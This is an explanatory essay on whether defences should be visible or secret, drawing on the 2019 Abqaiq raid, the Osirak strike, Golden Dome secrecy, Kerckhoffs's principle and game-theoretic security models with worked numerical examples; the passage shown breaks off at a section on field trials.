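# When attackers can see the defence: evidence from missile defence, war and AI security

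## What attackers can learn about a defence, and how they use it

An attacker who can observe a defence can plan around it, but may also be deterred by it, and an outsider who can observe it may notice that it does not work. Military planners, cryptographers, software engineers and AI developers have all had to decide which facts about a defence are worth hiding, from whom, and for how long. Their answers differ a great deal. Cryptographers publish their ciphers and guard only the keys, while the US Department of Defense will not say how many interceptors its planned national missile shield will have.

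On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. Saudi Arabia had invested heavily in air defence since the 1970s, but its defences did not stop the raid. The Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses* reports that most of the defences protecting the area faced east instead of covering all directions. The raid apparently came from the north, near the border with Iraq and Kuwait, and flew low, where the curvature of the earth hides a missile from ground radar until it is close. A confidential United Nations report, which Crisis Group quotes from press accounts, also described the attack on both sites as coming from the north. The Washington Institute attributes the attack to Iran and judges that Iran "likely recognized" the weak points after decades of watching. This is an inference from the route and from Iran's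 opportunities to observe the defences, and no captured plan confirms it.

Attackers could discover several kinds of fact about the Saudi defence. *Capability* is what a defence can do, such as the speed, range or number of targets it can handle. The kingdom's older Skyguard guns and Shahine missiles, for instance, are suited to aircraft and struggle against small, slow drones. *Posture* is how the defender deploys the defence, including where its parts are, how many there are and when they operate. The Saudi radars, for example, faced east. *Policy* is the rule, or the odds, by which a defender assigns its resources, and *placement* is where those resources actually are on a given day. Saudi policy had favoured the northeast, against Iran, and later the southwest, against the Houthi movement in Yemen. An example of placement is the location of one mobile battery on the morning of the raid.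 A *key*, a term from cryptography, is a small secret that its owner can easily replace once it is exposed, and the Saudi radars had no equivalent.

An attacker may know one of these and not another. Brochures on the Patriot, the American air-defence missile that the Saudis use, would reveal its range but not which way its radar pointed, and for the raid on Abqaiq the direction mattered far more. Placement and timing were also central to an earlier case. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, American AWACS aircraft, which carry a powerful airborne radar, were flying over Saudi Arabia but did not detect the jets. *"Thunderous Surprise" for U.S. Intelligence*, a press report in the CIA's files, explains that the jets flew beneath the normal radar beams and that the radar was aimed east over the Persian Gulf, hundreds of miles from their path. Some experts suspected that Israel knew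 the AWACS schedule and planned the raid around it. If they were right, Israel did not need to defeat the radar's capability because it knew where the radar would be pointed.

### Four ways of learning

Attackers learn such things from the defender's own publications, by surveillance, by probing, and from the results of earlier attacks.

Publications reveal more than their authors intend. The Pentagon classifies its stock of interceptors for THAAD, a US system that shoots down ballistic missiles. But annual procurement figures give a rough approximation, according to *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, also from CSIS, combines budget data with reports of how many interceptors US forces fired in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, though it acknowledges that such estimates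 are difficult.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, shows that a defender who has to hire hundreds of companies can narrow this channel but will have trouble closing it. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* that he had kept away from the press, think tanks and industry consortia to protect the capability from adversaries. By then he had also briefed more than 350 firms in classified sessions. But the Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes* describes one of the department's own solicitations, public since December 2025, which gives figures for the space-based interceptors' propulsion speed, their intercept time and the altitude at which they must strike.

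Surveillance is harder to stop, because a working radar transmits signals that others can detect. The open-source analysis *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* uses interference from Saudi air-defence radars to question whether the 2019 raid caught the kingdom off guard. Whether or not that conclusion is right, an outsider with no access to Saudi secrets could pick up the interference. Camouflage, decoys and movement make surveillance more difficult but don't prevent it.

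Probing means provoking the defence in order to watch the response. Israeli aircraft flew deep into Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Lebanon "every three weeks or so", Richard Viets, US ambassador to Jordan from 1981 to 1984, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats. He thought the flights were meant partly for psychological effect and partly to monitor air defences and tracking, to build a profile of the reaction that a real attack would meet. Time's *Attack* reported that the pilots bound for Osirak followed a secret route through places near the Jordanian, Saudi and Iraqi borders that Arab radars did not cover. Neither account links the flights to the route, though such flights would have been useful for planning it. In the Saudi case, two drones from Iraq had struck oil pumping stations in May 2019, and the Washington Institute says that this attack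 "may have been intended" as a test of the same northern weakness. A defender could keep its radars off so that a prober has nothing to record, but it cannot tell beforehand which intruders are only probing.

Attackers also learn from their earlier attacks. By the Saudi count, the Houthis launched 1,204 drones and 1,207 missiles and long-range rockets across the border between March 2015 and August 2019. An attacker knows what it launched and can often find out what arrived, since a government may suppress pictures of the damage but can hardly hide a burning oil plant. Defenders learn from the same attacks. Saudi crews on the Yemen front became good at using human spotters to steer a narrow radar beam onto small targets, a skill the northern crews lacked.

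So publication is the only one of these channels that a defender controls, and that control is incomplete. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only for facts that attackers would not learn anyway from surveillance, probing or past attacks. For example, keeping a radar's direction secret protects very little if the radar has faced east for years.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that a visible defence helps the attacker rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

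1. Every defence has gaps.
2. The attacker can learn where they are.
3. The attacker can exploit them before the defender closes them, or more cheaply than the defender can close them.
4. The attacker's gain exceeds what the defender gains by being seen.

For air defence, the claim about gaps is hard to dispute. The Washington Institute notes that even a well-resourced network cannot protect every approach from every threat. Where geography leaves no gap, attackers can create one through *saturation*, which means sending more threats at once than the defence can engage. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which costs programmes for the US Congress, estimated that a notional national shield would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program* (2026), from members of Congress, points out that the shield's space-based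 interceptors would engage an attack of ten missiles. The claim would be false of a defence with no open side and more capacity than any attacker could exhaust. Mathematics supplies one real example. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined perfect secrecy as the case in which an intercepted message does not change the enemy's estimate of how likely each possible meaning is. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* proved that ciphers with this property exist, and that they need at least as many keys as there are possible messages; an attacker gains nothing from knowing how such a cipher works.

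Whether the attacker can find the gaps depends on how well the defender keeps its secrets and how quickly the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recount that the United States secretly tracked Soviet ballistic-missile submarines with great success in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed the capability, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of what they had lost. The premise that the attacker can find the gaps was false until the secret got out. It can also be false when the attacker knows the method, if the defender moves things around faster than the attacker can look. Randomised defence uses this idea, so the attacker knows the odds of each arrangement but not which one is in use that day.

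The third premise concerns how quickly attackers and defenders can adapt, and how much each must spend to do so. A *countermeasure* is a change in the attacker's weapon, route, timing or target made to get past a particular defence. An *adaptive attacker* designs the attack after learning something about the defence. At Abqaiq, the countermeasure was to take an indirect route around the defence. *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* estimates that some of the drones may have cost as little as $15,000. The raid cut Saudi oil production by more than half. About two months later, an industry source told Defense News that the Saudis were still realigning their systems towards all-round cover (*How can Saudi Arabia secure its airspace?*, 2019).

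Learning about a defence doesn't help attackers when adapting to it isn't worth the effort or expense, or takes longer than the defender needs to repair it. Green and Long note that most weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy has learned about them. By contrast, the Soviets could have responded when Washington published its intercepts of their air-defence radio after the downing of a Korean airliner in 1983. But changing their procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and a powerful bureaucracy was likely to resist it.

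Being seen brings the defender three benefits, so it harms the defender overall only if the attacker gains more. The most familiar benefit is deterrence. A weapon can deter only adversaries who know about it. Green and Long add that adversaries tend to disbelieve a bare claim to possess one, while a convincing demonstration may show them how to counter it. One solution is to reveal what the weapon can do but hide how it works. They think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked and misleading them about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet counter-stealth system. This is consistent with their account but does not prove it, since counter-stealth is difficult in any case.

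Disclosure also allows outside scrutiny, and Golden Dome shows what happens without it. General Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion and says that the CBO priced something other than what his office is building. At a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *Sen King*, the CBO's David Mosher said that his office had estimated the cost of a notional system, not the department's, so neither figure can be used to check the other. In their letter, members of Congress take a sensible position. They accept that the department may withhold design details and performance specifications of certain systems, but object to its withholding the whole architecture, including the number of interceptors, from the people who have to fund it.

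Finally, disclosing a defence can reassure allies and the public. An ally cannot take comfort from a capability it does not know about. At the same hearing, Senator Angus King said that the public deserved clarity about what Golden Dome would accomplish.

Premise 4 fails when these benefits are large and the attacker can do little with the knowledge. Governments seem to reason this way. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. This finding describes what states do, and they may judge wrongly.

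### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Cryptographers settled the question for their own field in the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. It should be unbreakable in practice, and it should not need to be kept secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The cipher should also suit the telegraph, be portable, and be easy to use.

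In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the material part of a system (its tables, codebooks and machines). He argued that if too many people hold these materials, any engagement involving one of those people may compromise the whole system. An army that depends on such materials therefore has to restrict ciphers to its top commanders. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. The modern form of the rule, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. The principle requires designers to assume that attackers know the system, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the design.

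Shannon's version is that "the enemy knows the system being used". Write M for the message, E for the enciphered text, and Tᵢ for the transformation that key number i selects, so that

E = TᵢM.

Shannon assumed that the enemy knows every enciphering transformation the sender could use and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. He conceded that real codebreakers often know less, but argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system. He compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent discovers one's strategy.

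The opposite practice is *security through obscurity*, which relies on attackers not knowing how a defence works. Critics object to relying on secrecy, but Steven Bellovin, a computer-security researcher quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle/Citable Version*, sees nothing wrong with using it as an extra hurdle, since British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine were held back by not knowing how its keyboard connected to its rotors. Whether openness also improves a design, by bringing in people who find its flaws, is a separate question.

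Kerckhoffs's principle does not directly carry over to a radar site because of its requirement that the key be easy to change, which Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, say people often forget. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, generalises the principle to say that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Replacement matters because a key becomes less secure as attackers observe its use. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of intercepted English text are enough to single out one solution. When the sender picks a new key, the codebreaker has to start again.

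In Shannon's terms, a defender's policy corresponds to the probabilities pᵢ, and the day's placement to the key i. A radar fixed on one site and facing east is then a system with a single key of probability one. Shannon says such a system has no secrecy, because the enemy and the intended reader have the same information.

Interceptor stocks are also slow to rebuild. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before its war with Iran, used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, and waits about three and a half years for delivery of new ones. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that the THAAD interceptors fired in that war will not be fully replaced until the end of 2029. A larger stock would raise the number of missiles an attacker needs to saturate the defence, but it would not restore secrecy as a new cryptographic key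 does, because the purchase appears in the next budget. The Army, for example, has asked for 857 THAAD interceptors in fiscal year 2027. Radars are even scarcer, and the United States has only ever received 13 for THAAD.

The closest thing an air defence has to a cryptographic key is the position of its mobile parts. The Washington Institute advised the Saudis to move Patriot radars and short-range systems often and unpredictably, but this may be hard to sustain. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys at will a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through a long campaign, and he was writing about keys that an officer could memorise, which are easier to change than the position of a radar.

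## Game models of a defender who is watched

Moving the Saudi Patriot radars unpredictably, as the Washington Institute advised, would hide their current placement. But a patient observer could still learn the policy by recording where the radars had been and working out the odds of each position. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, can be used to calculate how much an attacker gains from knowing the placement or the policy.

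### Two sites and one guard

Suppose a defender has two sites, worth 3 and 1, and a single guard. An attacker will strike one of the sites. If the guard is there, the attack does no damage. Otherwise, the defender loses the site's value and the attacker gains the same amount. A game like this, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss, is *zero-sum*.

An attacker who sees where the guard is placed strikes the unguarded site. The defender then loses 3 if the guard is at the poorer site and 1 if the guard is at the richer site, so the defender's best choice is to guard the richer site every day.

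Now let the guard cover the richer site with probability p, and let the attacker know p but not the day's placement. An attack on the richer site succeeds only when the guard is at the other one, so its expected damage is 3(1 − p). An attack on the poorer site succeeds when the guard is at the richer one, so its expected damage is p. The attacker picks the better of the two, and the defender's expected loss is

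L(p) = max{3(1 − p), p}.

3(1 − p) falls as p rises, so the larger of 3(1 − p) and p is smallest when they are equal, which gives p = 3/4. The guard is then at the richer site three days in four, and the expected loss is 0.75.

An attacker who had never learned those odds could do just as well. If it strikes the richer site with probability q, its expected gain is 1 − q when the guard is at the richer site and 3q when the guard is at the poorer one. At q = 1/4 both equal 0.75, so the attacker can expect 0.75 wherever the guard is. Learning the odds would not raise that figure, because the defender can hold the attacker to 0.75 whichever site it strikes.

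Learning the guard's placement does help the attacker. A defender who knows that the placement is visible guards the richer site permanently, and its average loss rises from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25 for the attacker. The attacker gains more if the defender hasn't noticed the leak. If the guard keeps moving at the old odds while the attacker secretly watches, the defender loses 1 on three days in four and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. The attacker then gains 0.75, but two-thirds of that gain disappears once the defender finds out and keeps the guard at the richer site.

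Hiding the odds can still help against an attacker who guesses badly, but only if the defender gives up the safe odds. At p = 3/4 both sites offer the attacker the same 0.75, so guessing badly doesn't reduce its expected gain. If the attacker knows nothing and tosses a coin, the expected loss is ½ × 3(1 − p) + ½ × p, or 1.5 − p. This falls to its minimum of 0.5 when the guard always stays at the richer site, which is 0.25 less than the loss with the safe odds. But if the attacker discovers this, it will hit the poorer site and the loss will be 1, which is 0.25 more than with the safe odds. Always guarding the richer site is therefore worthwhile only if the defender puts the chance of discovery below one half, an estimate the safe odds don't require.

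John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the agreement between the two calculations is no accident. Write u(x, y) for the attacker's expected gain when the defender uses odds x and the attacker uses odds y. In every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options,

min over x of max over y of u(x, y) = max over y of min over x of u(x, y).

On the left, the defender chooses its odds first and the attacker responds. On the right, the attacker goes first. The two values are equal by the *minimax theorem*, so neither side loses by having its odds known. A defensive policy can therefore be public as long as the day's placement stays secret, much like a cipher under Kerckhoffs's principle, where only the key must be secret. This requires that the defender can randomise, that the attacker cannot see the result of the draw, and that the two sides want exactly opposite things.

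### Commitment when interests are not exactly opposed

Real attackers and defenders rarely want exactly opposite things. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. The defender can then do better by publishing its policy than by hiding it. *Commitment* means that the defender fixes its policy first and lets the attacker see it before the attacker chooses what to do. Economists call a game played in this order a *Stackelberg game*.

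*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the advantage with a small game between a leader and a follower. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets one more from a than from b, whatever the follower does. If both move at the same time, the leader plays a, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead publicly commits to playing a and b with equal odds, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays d and the leader averages 2.5. (The leader can also make d the follower's better choice by playing b slightly more often.) This depends on the follower seeing the commitment. Otherwise the leader would be tempted to go back to a, and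 the follower would expect that.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Under the same rule for ties, a leader who commits to the best available policy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its equilibrium strategy.

But security forces often don't know whether anyone is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues asked whether the best policy for a watched defender is also sound for an unwatched one. In the games they studied, covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. They found that if the attacker can strike only one target, the policy is also sound for an unwatched defender, as long as a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group.

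The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. It then shows that the best policy to commit to must also achieve this minimum. Suppose a committed policy left the attacker with more. The defender could take a policy that achieves the minimum and reduce its cover slightly, so that the attacker still preferred the same targets as under the committed policy but found them better covered. The defender would then be better off, so the committed policy cannot have been the best one. The condition matters because reducing the cover means leaving some targets out of a guard's round.

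Police at Los Angeles airport used a program based on these games to place checkpoints and dog patrols. The airport satisfies the condition because each patrol covers one place. US air marshals do not satisfy it, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back.

When the condition fails, publishing a policy can have a large effect. In one of their examples, the guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to strike 3 or 4. The defender gets 10 from an attack on target 1 if it is guarded and 9 if it is not, but −2 or −3 from an attack on target 2. A watched defender guards the first pair only half the time. This makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive to the attacker, who strikes target 1 (again settling the tie in the defender's favour), and the defender averages 9.5. An unwatched defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, so it always guards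 the first pair. The attacker expects this and strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. The defender therefore benefits from leaving a visible gap, which steers the attack to target 1.

The result also assumes a single attack, whereas the raid of September 2019 hit Abqaiq and Khurais together. Another example in the same paper has two simultaneous attacks and one guard. The defender loses 12 if target 1 is attacked without a guard, and 11 if the guard is there. An attack on target 2 or 3 loses the defender 3 or 7 respectively without a guard, and nothing with one. A watched defender splits the guard between targets 1 and 3. This deters the attacker from hitting target 1, and the payoffs give an expected loss of 6.5. An unwatched guard cannot deter anyone and would reduce the loss at target 1 by only 1, so the defender splits the guard between targets 2 and 3 instead. The attacker then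 always hits target 1, and the expected loss is 14.1.

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the committed policy fails to be a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who had to cover targets in groups of two or three, it failed in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once the defender had enough different groupings to choose from. With two or three attacks at once, it failed much more often. The theory is therefore much less helpful to a defender who expects several attacks at once and cannot tell whether the enemy knows its policy.

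As a starting point for that case, they suggest a model in which the defender commits to its odds, and the attacker observes them with probability p_obs and otherwise learns nothing. At p_obs = 1 this is the Stackelberg game, and at p_obs = 0 it is the game in which both sides move at once. If the committed policy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice for every value in between, so the defender does not need to estimate p_obs. Otherwise the right policy may differ from the policies at both extremes, and they leave efficient ways of finding it to later research.

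### How one sighting gives away the rest

In the games above, the attacker sees the whole placement or none of it. Surveillance more often reveals only a part, such as one gate or one battery. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyses a zero-sum example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 when the target is guarded and loses 2 when it is not. If the attacker strikes target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 when the target is guarded and loses 1 when it is not. Without a leak, the best policy guards targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0 whichever target is attacked.

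Now let the attacker check target 1 before choosing. The defender's result depends on how it pairs the guards, which made no difference before.

| How often the guards cover each pair | Payoff when target 1 has a guard | Payoff when target 1 has none | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: 2/3; 3 and 4: 1/3 | −1 | −2 | −4/3 |
| 1 and 2: 10/27; 3 and 4: 1/27; each of the other four pairs: 4/27 | −1/3 | −2 | −8/9 |
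| 1 and 2: 5/9; 1 and 3: 2/9; 1 and 4: 2/9 | −1/3 | never happens | −1/3 |

The first two rows give every target the same total cover. When the defender uses only two pairs, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. Mixing all six pairs makes that sighting less informative and cuts the loss by a third. The best policy is to guard target 1 all the time, so that looking at it reveals nothing, and to accept thinner cover elsewhere. This requires the defender to know which target is leaking. Xu and colleagues proved that even with this knowledge, computing the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve large cases efficiently.

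One sighting reveals something about other targets because the number of guards is limited, so a guard in one place is a guard missing from another. In the two-site example, a look at either site reveals everything. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, proved a general version. They measure the attacker's uncertainty about a target by its *entropy*, which is zero when the attacker knows whether the target has a guard and highest when the odds are even. Let Xᵢ record whether target i has a guard, and H(Xᵢ) be its entropy. If target k has a guard on some days and not on others, and the defender always uses all its guards, then on average

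Σ H(Xᵢ | Xₖ) < Σ H(Xᵢ), summing over every target i other than k.

Checking any such target lowers the attacker's total uncertainty about the others.

How much watching helps the attacker depends on how the defender randomises. Software for these games usually mixes a small number of plans because that is quick to compute. Xu and colleagues describe two rangers who use a mixture of three patrol plans to protect four areas of a reserve in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. A poacher who checks one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. The poacher can do this without knowing the probability that each area is guarded, even though those probabilities are what the defender intended.

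Their remedy is to keep those odds and choose the mixture of plans with the greatest entropy, which spreads the patrols over as many combinations as the odds allow. Moving a battery between two familiar sites on alternate weeks is therefore a poor way to be unpredictable, even if each site gets the right share of cover. The remedy also doesn't require the defender to guess where the leak is. If a defender strengthens the target it believes the enemy is watching, the enemy can spread false hints about what it is watching and draw the guards away from its real objective.

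### Hiding strength, bluffing and telling part of the truth

In the models so far, the attacker knows how many guards there are. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) lets the defender hide that number. For example, a police station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. If an unguarded district is attacked, the police lose 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C.

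If the number of patrols is public, the station with one patrol splits it evenly between A and B and expects to lose 6. With two patrols, it covers A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, and expects to lose 1.5. Suppose instead that on days with two patrols the station shows one, puts the other in plain clothes, and keeps both A and B covered. The attacker sees one patrol either way. By attacking A or B, it expects to gain 6 on the half of days when the station has one patrol and 0 on the other half. That average of 3 is better than the 2 available at C, so it attacks A or B. The station's expected loss over all days falls from 3.75 to 3.

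Guo and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games of this kind the defender never does worse by being able to hide resources, because an attacker who cannot tell a strong day from a weak one cannot choose the best reply to either. This result can fail when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed. If the station also gains 8 from an arrest in C, showing both patrols on strong days draws the attacker to C and is worth 0.5 to the station, while hiding one is worth 0. The model gives some support to the Pentagon's refusal to say how many interceptors Golden Dome will have. But the attacker in the example always attacks somewhere, so the model cannot show whether a visible second patrol would have deterred the attack altogether.

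Deterrence does appear in the models of Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) collects the reasons game theorists had found for a defender to conceal or misstate how it allocates its resources. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender who can disclose its allocation truthfully, lie about it or keep it secret. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) summarises the findings of this work and extends it to repeated attacks. If the attacker already knows everything about the defender except the allocation, and telling the truth costs no more than silence or lying, the defender should tell the truth. Secrecy or lying can benefit the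 defender only when it also has other private information, such as how well its defences work, what they cost or how valuable the target is.

Even then, secrecy helped the defender only at certain attack costs in the numerical examples. In one example, a successful attack is worth 20 to the attacker. An ordinary defender's patrols let through one attack in three, so attacking it is worth about 6.67 before costs. An unusually effective defender lets through one in five, so attacking it is worth 4. If an attack costs 2, the attacker strikes whatever the defender announces, and if it costs 8, the attacker stays away whatever the defender announces. At a cost of 4, only the ordinary defender is worth attacking, so the effective one gains by revealing its strength. In equilibrium it does this by keeping silent in the first of two periods. Staying silent has a cost that the ordinary defender doesn't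 take on, so the attacker infers that the silent defender is strong and leaves it alone in the second period.

The model also has an equilibrium in which some defenders bluff. They find patrols expensive, so they buy fixed equipment but announce patrols anyway. Suppose an attack costs 8. A target with patrols is again worth 6.67 to attack, and a target with only new equipment is worth 10. Nine in ten defenders really do patrol, so the attacker values a target with announced patrols at 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 10, or about 7. That is less than the cost of attacking, so the attacker stays away. If the attacker learns in the next period what the defender actually bought, the bluff cannot work again. If it never learns, the bluff can last through both periods at some attack costs. How long a secret about a defence is worth keeping therefore depends partly on whether the attacker can inspect the defence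 afterwards.

A defender's spending can also reveal private information. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows how vulnerable its sites are and an attacker who sees only the spending. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage if an attack comes, but may also reveal the weakness and so attract the attack. Powell found that if money improves weak sites no more than strong ones, the defender generally spends the same way whatever it knows about the weaknesses, so that the attacker can infer nothing from the budget. If weak sites are easier to improve, the defender may do better to fix them, even if this reveals where they are. The hidden information in Powell's model is about capability, so the result doesn't conflict with the minimax theorem, which covers games in which both sides know what each outcome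 is worth.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who does not know which targets the attacker prefers. The attacker sees how the defender allocates its resources, and strengthening one location makes an attack elsewhere more likely, as the paper's 2005 draft explains. The defender can use this to steer the attacker, and may do best to leave one location undefended. It may even prefer that location to be more vulnerable when it could reduce the risk there at no cost.

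Publishing defences to steer an attack becomes risky when the defender badly misjudges what the attacker wants. *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2015) compares a government that discloses its defences with one that keeps them secret, when only the terrorist knows how it values the targets. Disclosure gives the government a considerable advantage only if the two sides value the targets similarly. If they don't, a government that discloses may overspend on targets it values highly, or leave targets it values less open to attack and lose more there. Under secrecy, the government defends every target to some degree, which protects it better against its own mistakes.

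A defender can also release only part of what it knows. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can help when the defender knows some changing fact that the attacker does not. In the paper's example, two rhinos graze each day on separate pastures, either both in the lowlands or both in the mountains. There are two pastures in each area. A ranger knows from radio tags which area the rhinos are in and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 by reaching an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger is guarding it, loses 0.5 by going to an empty pasture and gets 0 by staying at home. The ranger loses 10 if a rhino is poached.

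Their payoffs make the benefit easy to calculate. Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 55 days in 100, and each day the ranger guards one of the two pastures in the terrain where the rhinos are, chosen at random. A poacher who always tries the same lowland pasture expects 0.55 × ½ × 2 − 0.55 × ½ × 1 − 0.45 × 0.5, which is 0.05. This is slightly better than staying at home, so the poacher goes, and the ranger expects to lose 2.75 a day. The best schedule without announcements reduces that loss only a little. If the ranger instead publicly announces "lowlands" on 10 of the 55 lowland days and is otherwise silent, the rhinos are equally likely to be in either terrain on the 90 silent days, and the poacher's expected gain on those days falls to zero. If the poacher then stays at home, all the poaching happens on the 10 announced days, when half the attempts succeed, and the ranger's expected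 loss falls to 0.5 a day. The closer the rhinos come to an even split, the fewer announcements the ranger needs, and the ratio of the loss without announcements to the loss with them grows without limit.

The poacher must know the rule for the announcements, believe that the ranger follows it, and stay at home when there is nothing to gain by going. Rabinovich and colleagues justify this belief by assuming that the ranger's records are public and anyone can check them afterwards. They also show that such announcements are useless in a zero-sum game, because the attacker could always ignore them and secure its minimax payoff. Announcements are also useless if the defender's only private information is its own placement.

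### What the models leave out

Most of these games leave out the time and money that surveillance takes and the risk that it exposes the watcher. Korzhyk and colleagues note that attackers may not bother with it when security measures are hard to observe. In the two-site example, suppose that looking at the placement reduces the attacker's payoff by k, and that the attacker knows the odds without looking. If the guard is at the richer site with probability p, an attacker who looks gets 1 with probability p and 3 otherwise, minus k, for an average of 3 − 2p − k. An attacker who doesn't look gets p on average when p is at least 3/4. Looking stops being worthwhile once p reaches 1 − k/3, and the defender's loss is then also 1 − k/3. This loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.75 as k rises from 0 to 0.75, and stays at 0.75 for larger k. Camouflage and decoys that make surveillance harder without preventing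 it can therefore still reduce the damage, because they allow the defender to move the guard more often.

The models also assume attackers who reason well. In the police-station game, the attacker works out how often the station hides a patrol by considering what a rational station would do. Real attackers may reason less well, and Zhuang and colleagues cite work by the economist Vincent Crawford in which lies that take no resources to tell can succeed for this reason. JOINT DEFENDER, a model for placing missile interceptors, makes the opposite mistake of assuming that the attacker never suspects anything, so it probably overstates what hiding would achieve against a suspicious enemy.

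The favourable results about publishing a policy also depend on a defence that can move, since publishing a fixed radar's policy reveals where it is. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study computer networks in which the defender places detectors without randomising, because organisations find random responses hard to carry out. In their smallest example, the defender can protect one of four points. An attacker who knows which one takes an open short route and succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who must choose a short route without knowing succeeds 60% of the time if all four points are equally likely to be protected. They also compare fully informed, partly informed and uninformed attackers on networks drawn from real systems, assuming detectors that never miss. For a mobile industrial robot, where a few points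 lie on most of the routes to the targets, the best defence and the attacker's chance of success were the same in all three cases. The best defence did depend on what the attacker knew in Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable test network with four largely independent ways in and no single point that blocks them all.

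## Field trials of visible and unpredictable enforcement

These models are hard to test on wars because armies put their best defences where they expect the heaviest attacks. A well-defended site may suffer more raids than a neglected one even if the defence works. Generals will not place air-defence batteries at random to measure their effect, but police forces and regulators sometimes randomise their enforcement. If they choose at random which districts get a predictable defence, a later difference between those districts and the rest is due to either the defence or luck, and statistical tests can estimate how likely luck alone is to produce a difference that large.

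When researchers cannot assign a defence at random, they look for events that changed it for reasons unrelated to the threat. For example, *Essays In Health Economics & Economics of Crime* (Matsuzawa, 2025) uses court-ordered bans to study drink-driving checkpoints in the United States, because the timing of a long court case has little to do with how many people are driving drunk.

### Checkpoints and inspections that offenders could predict

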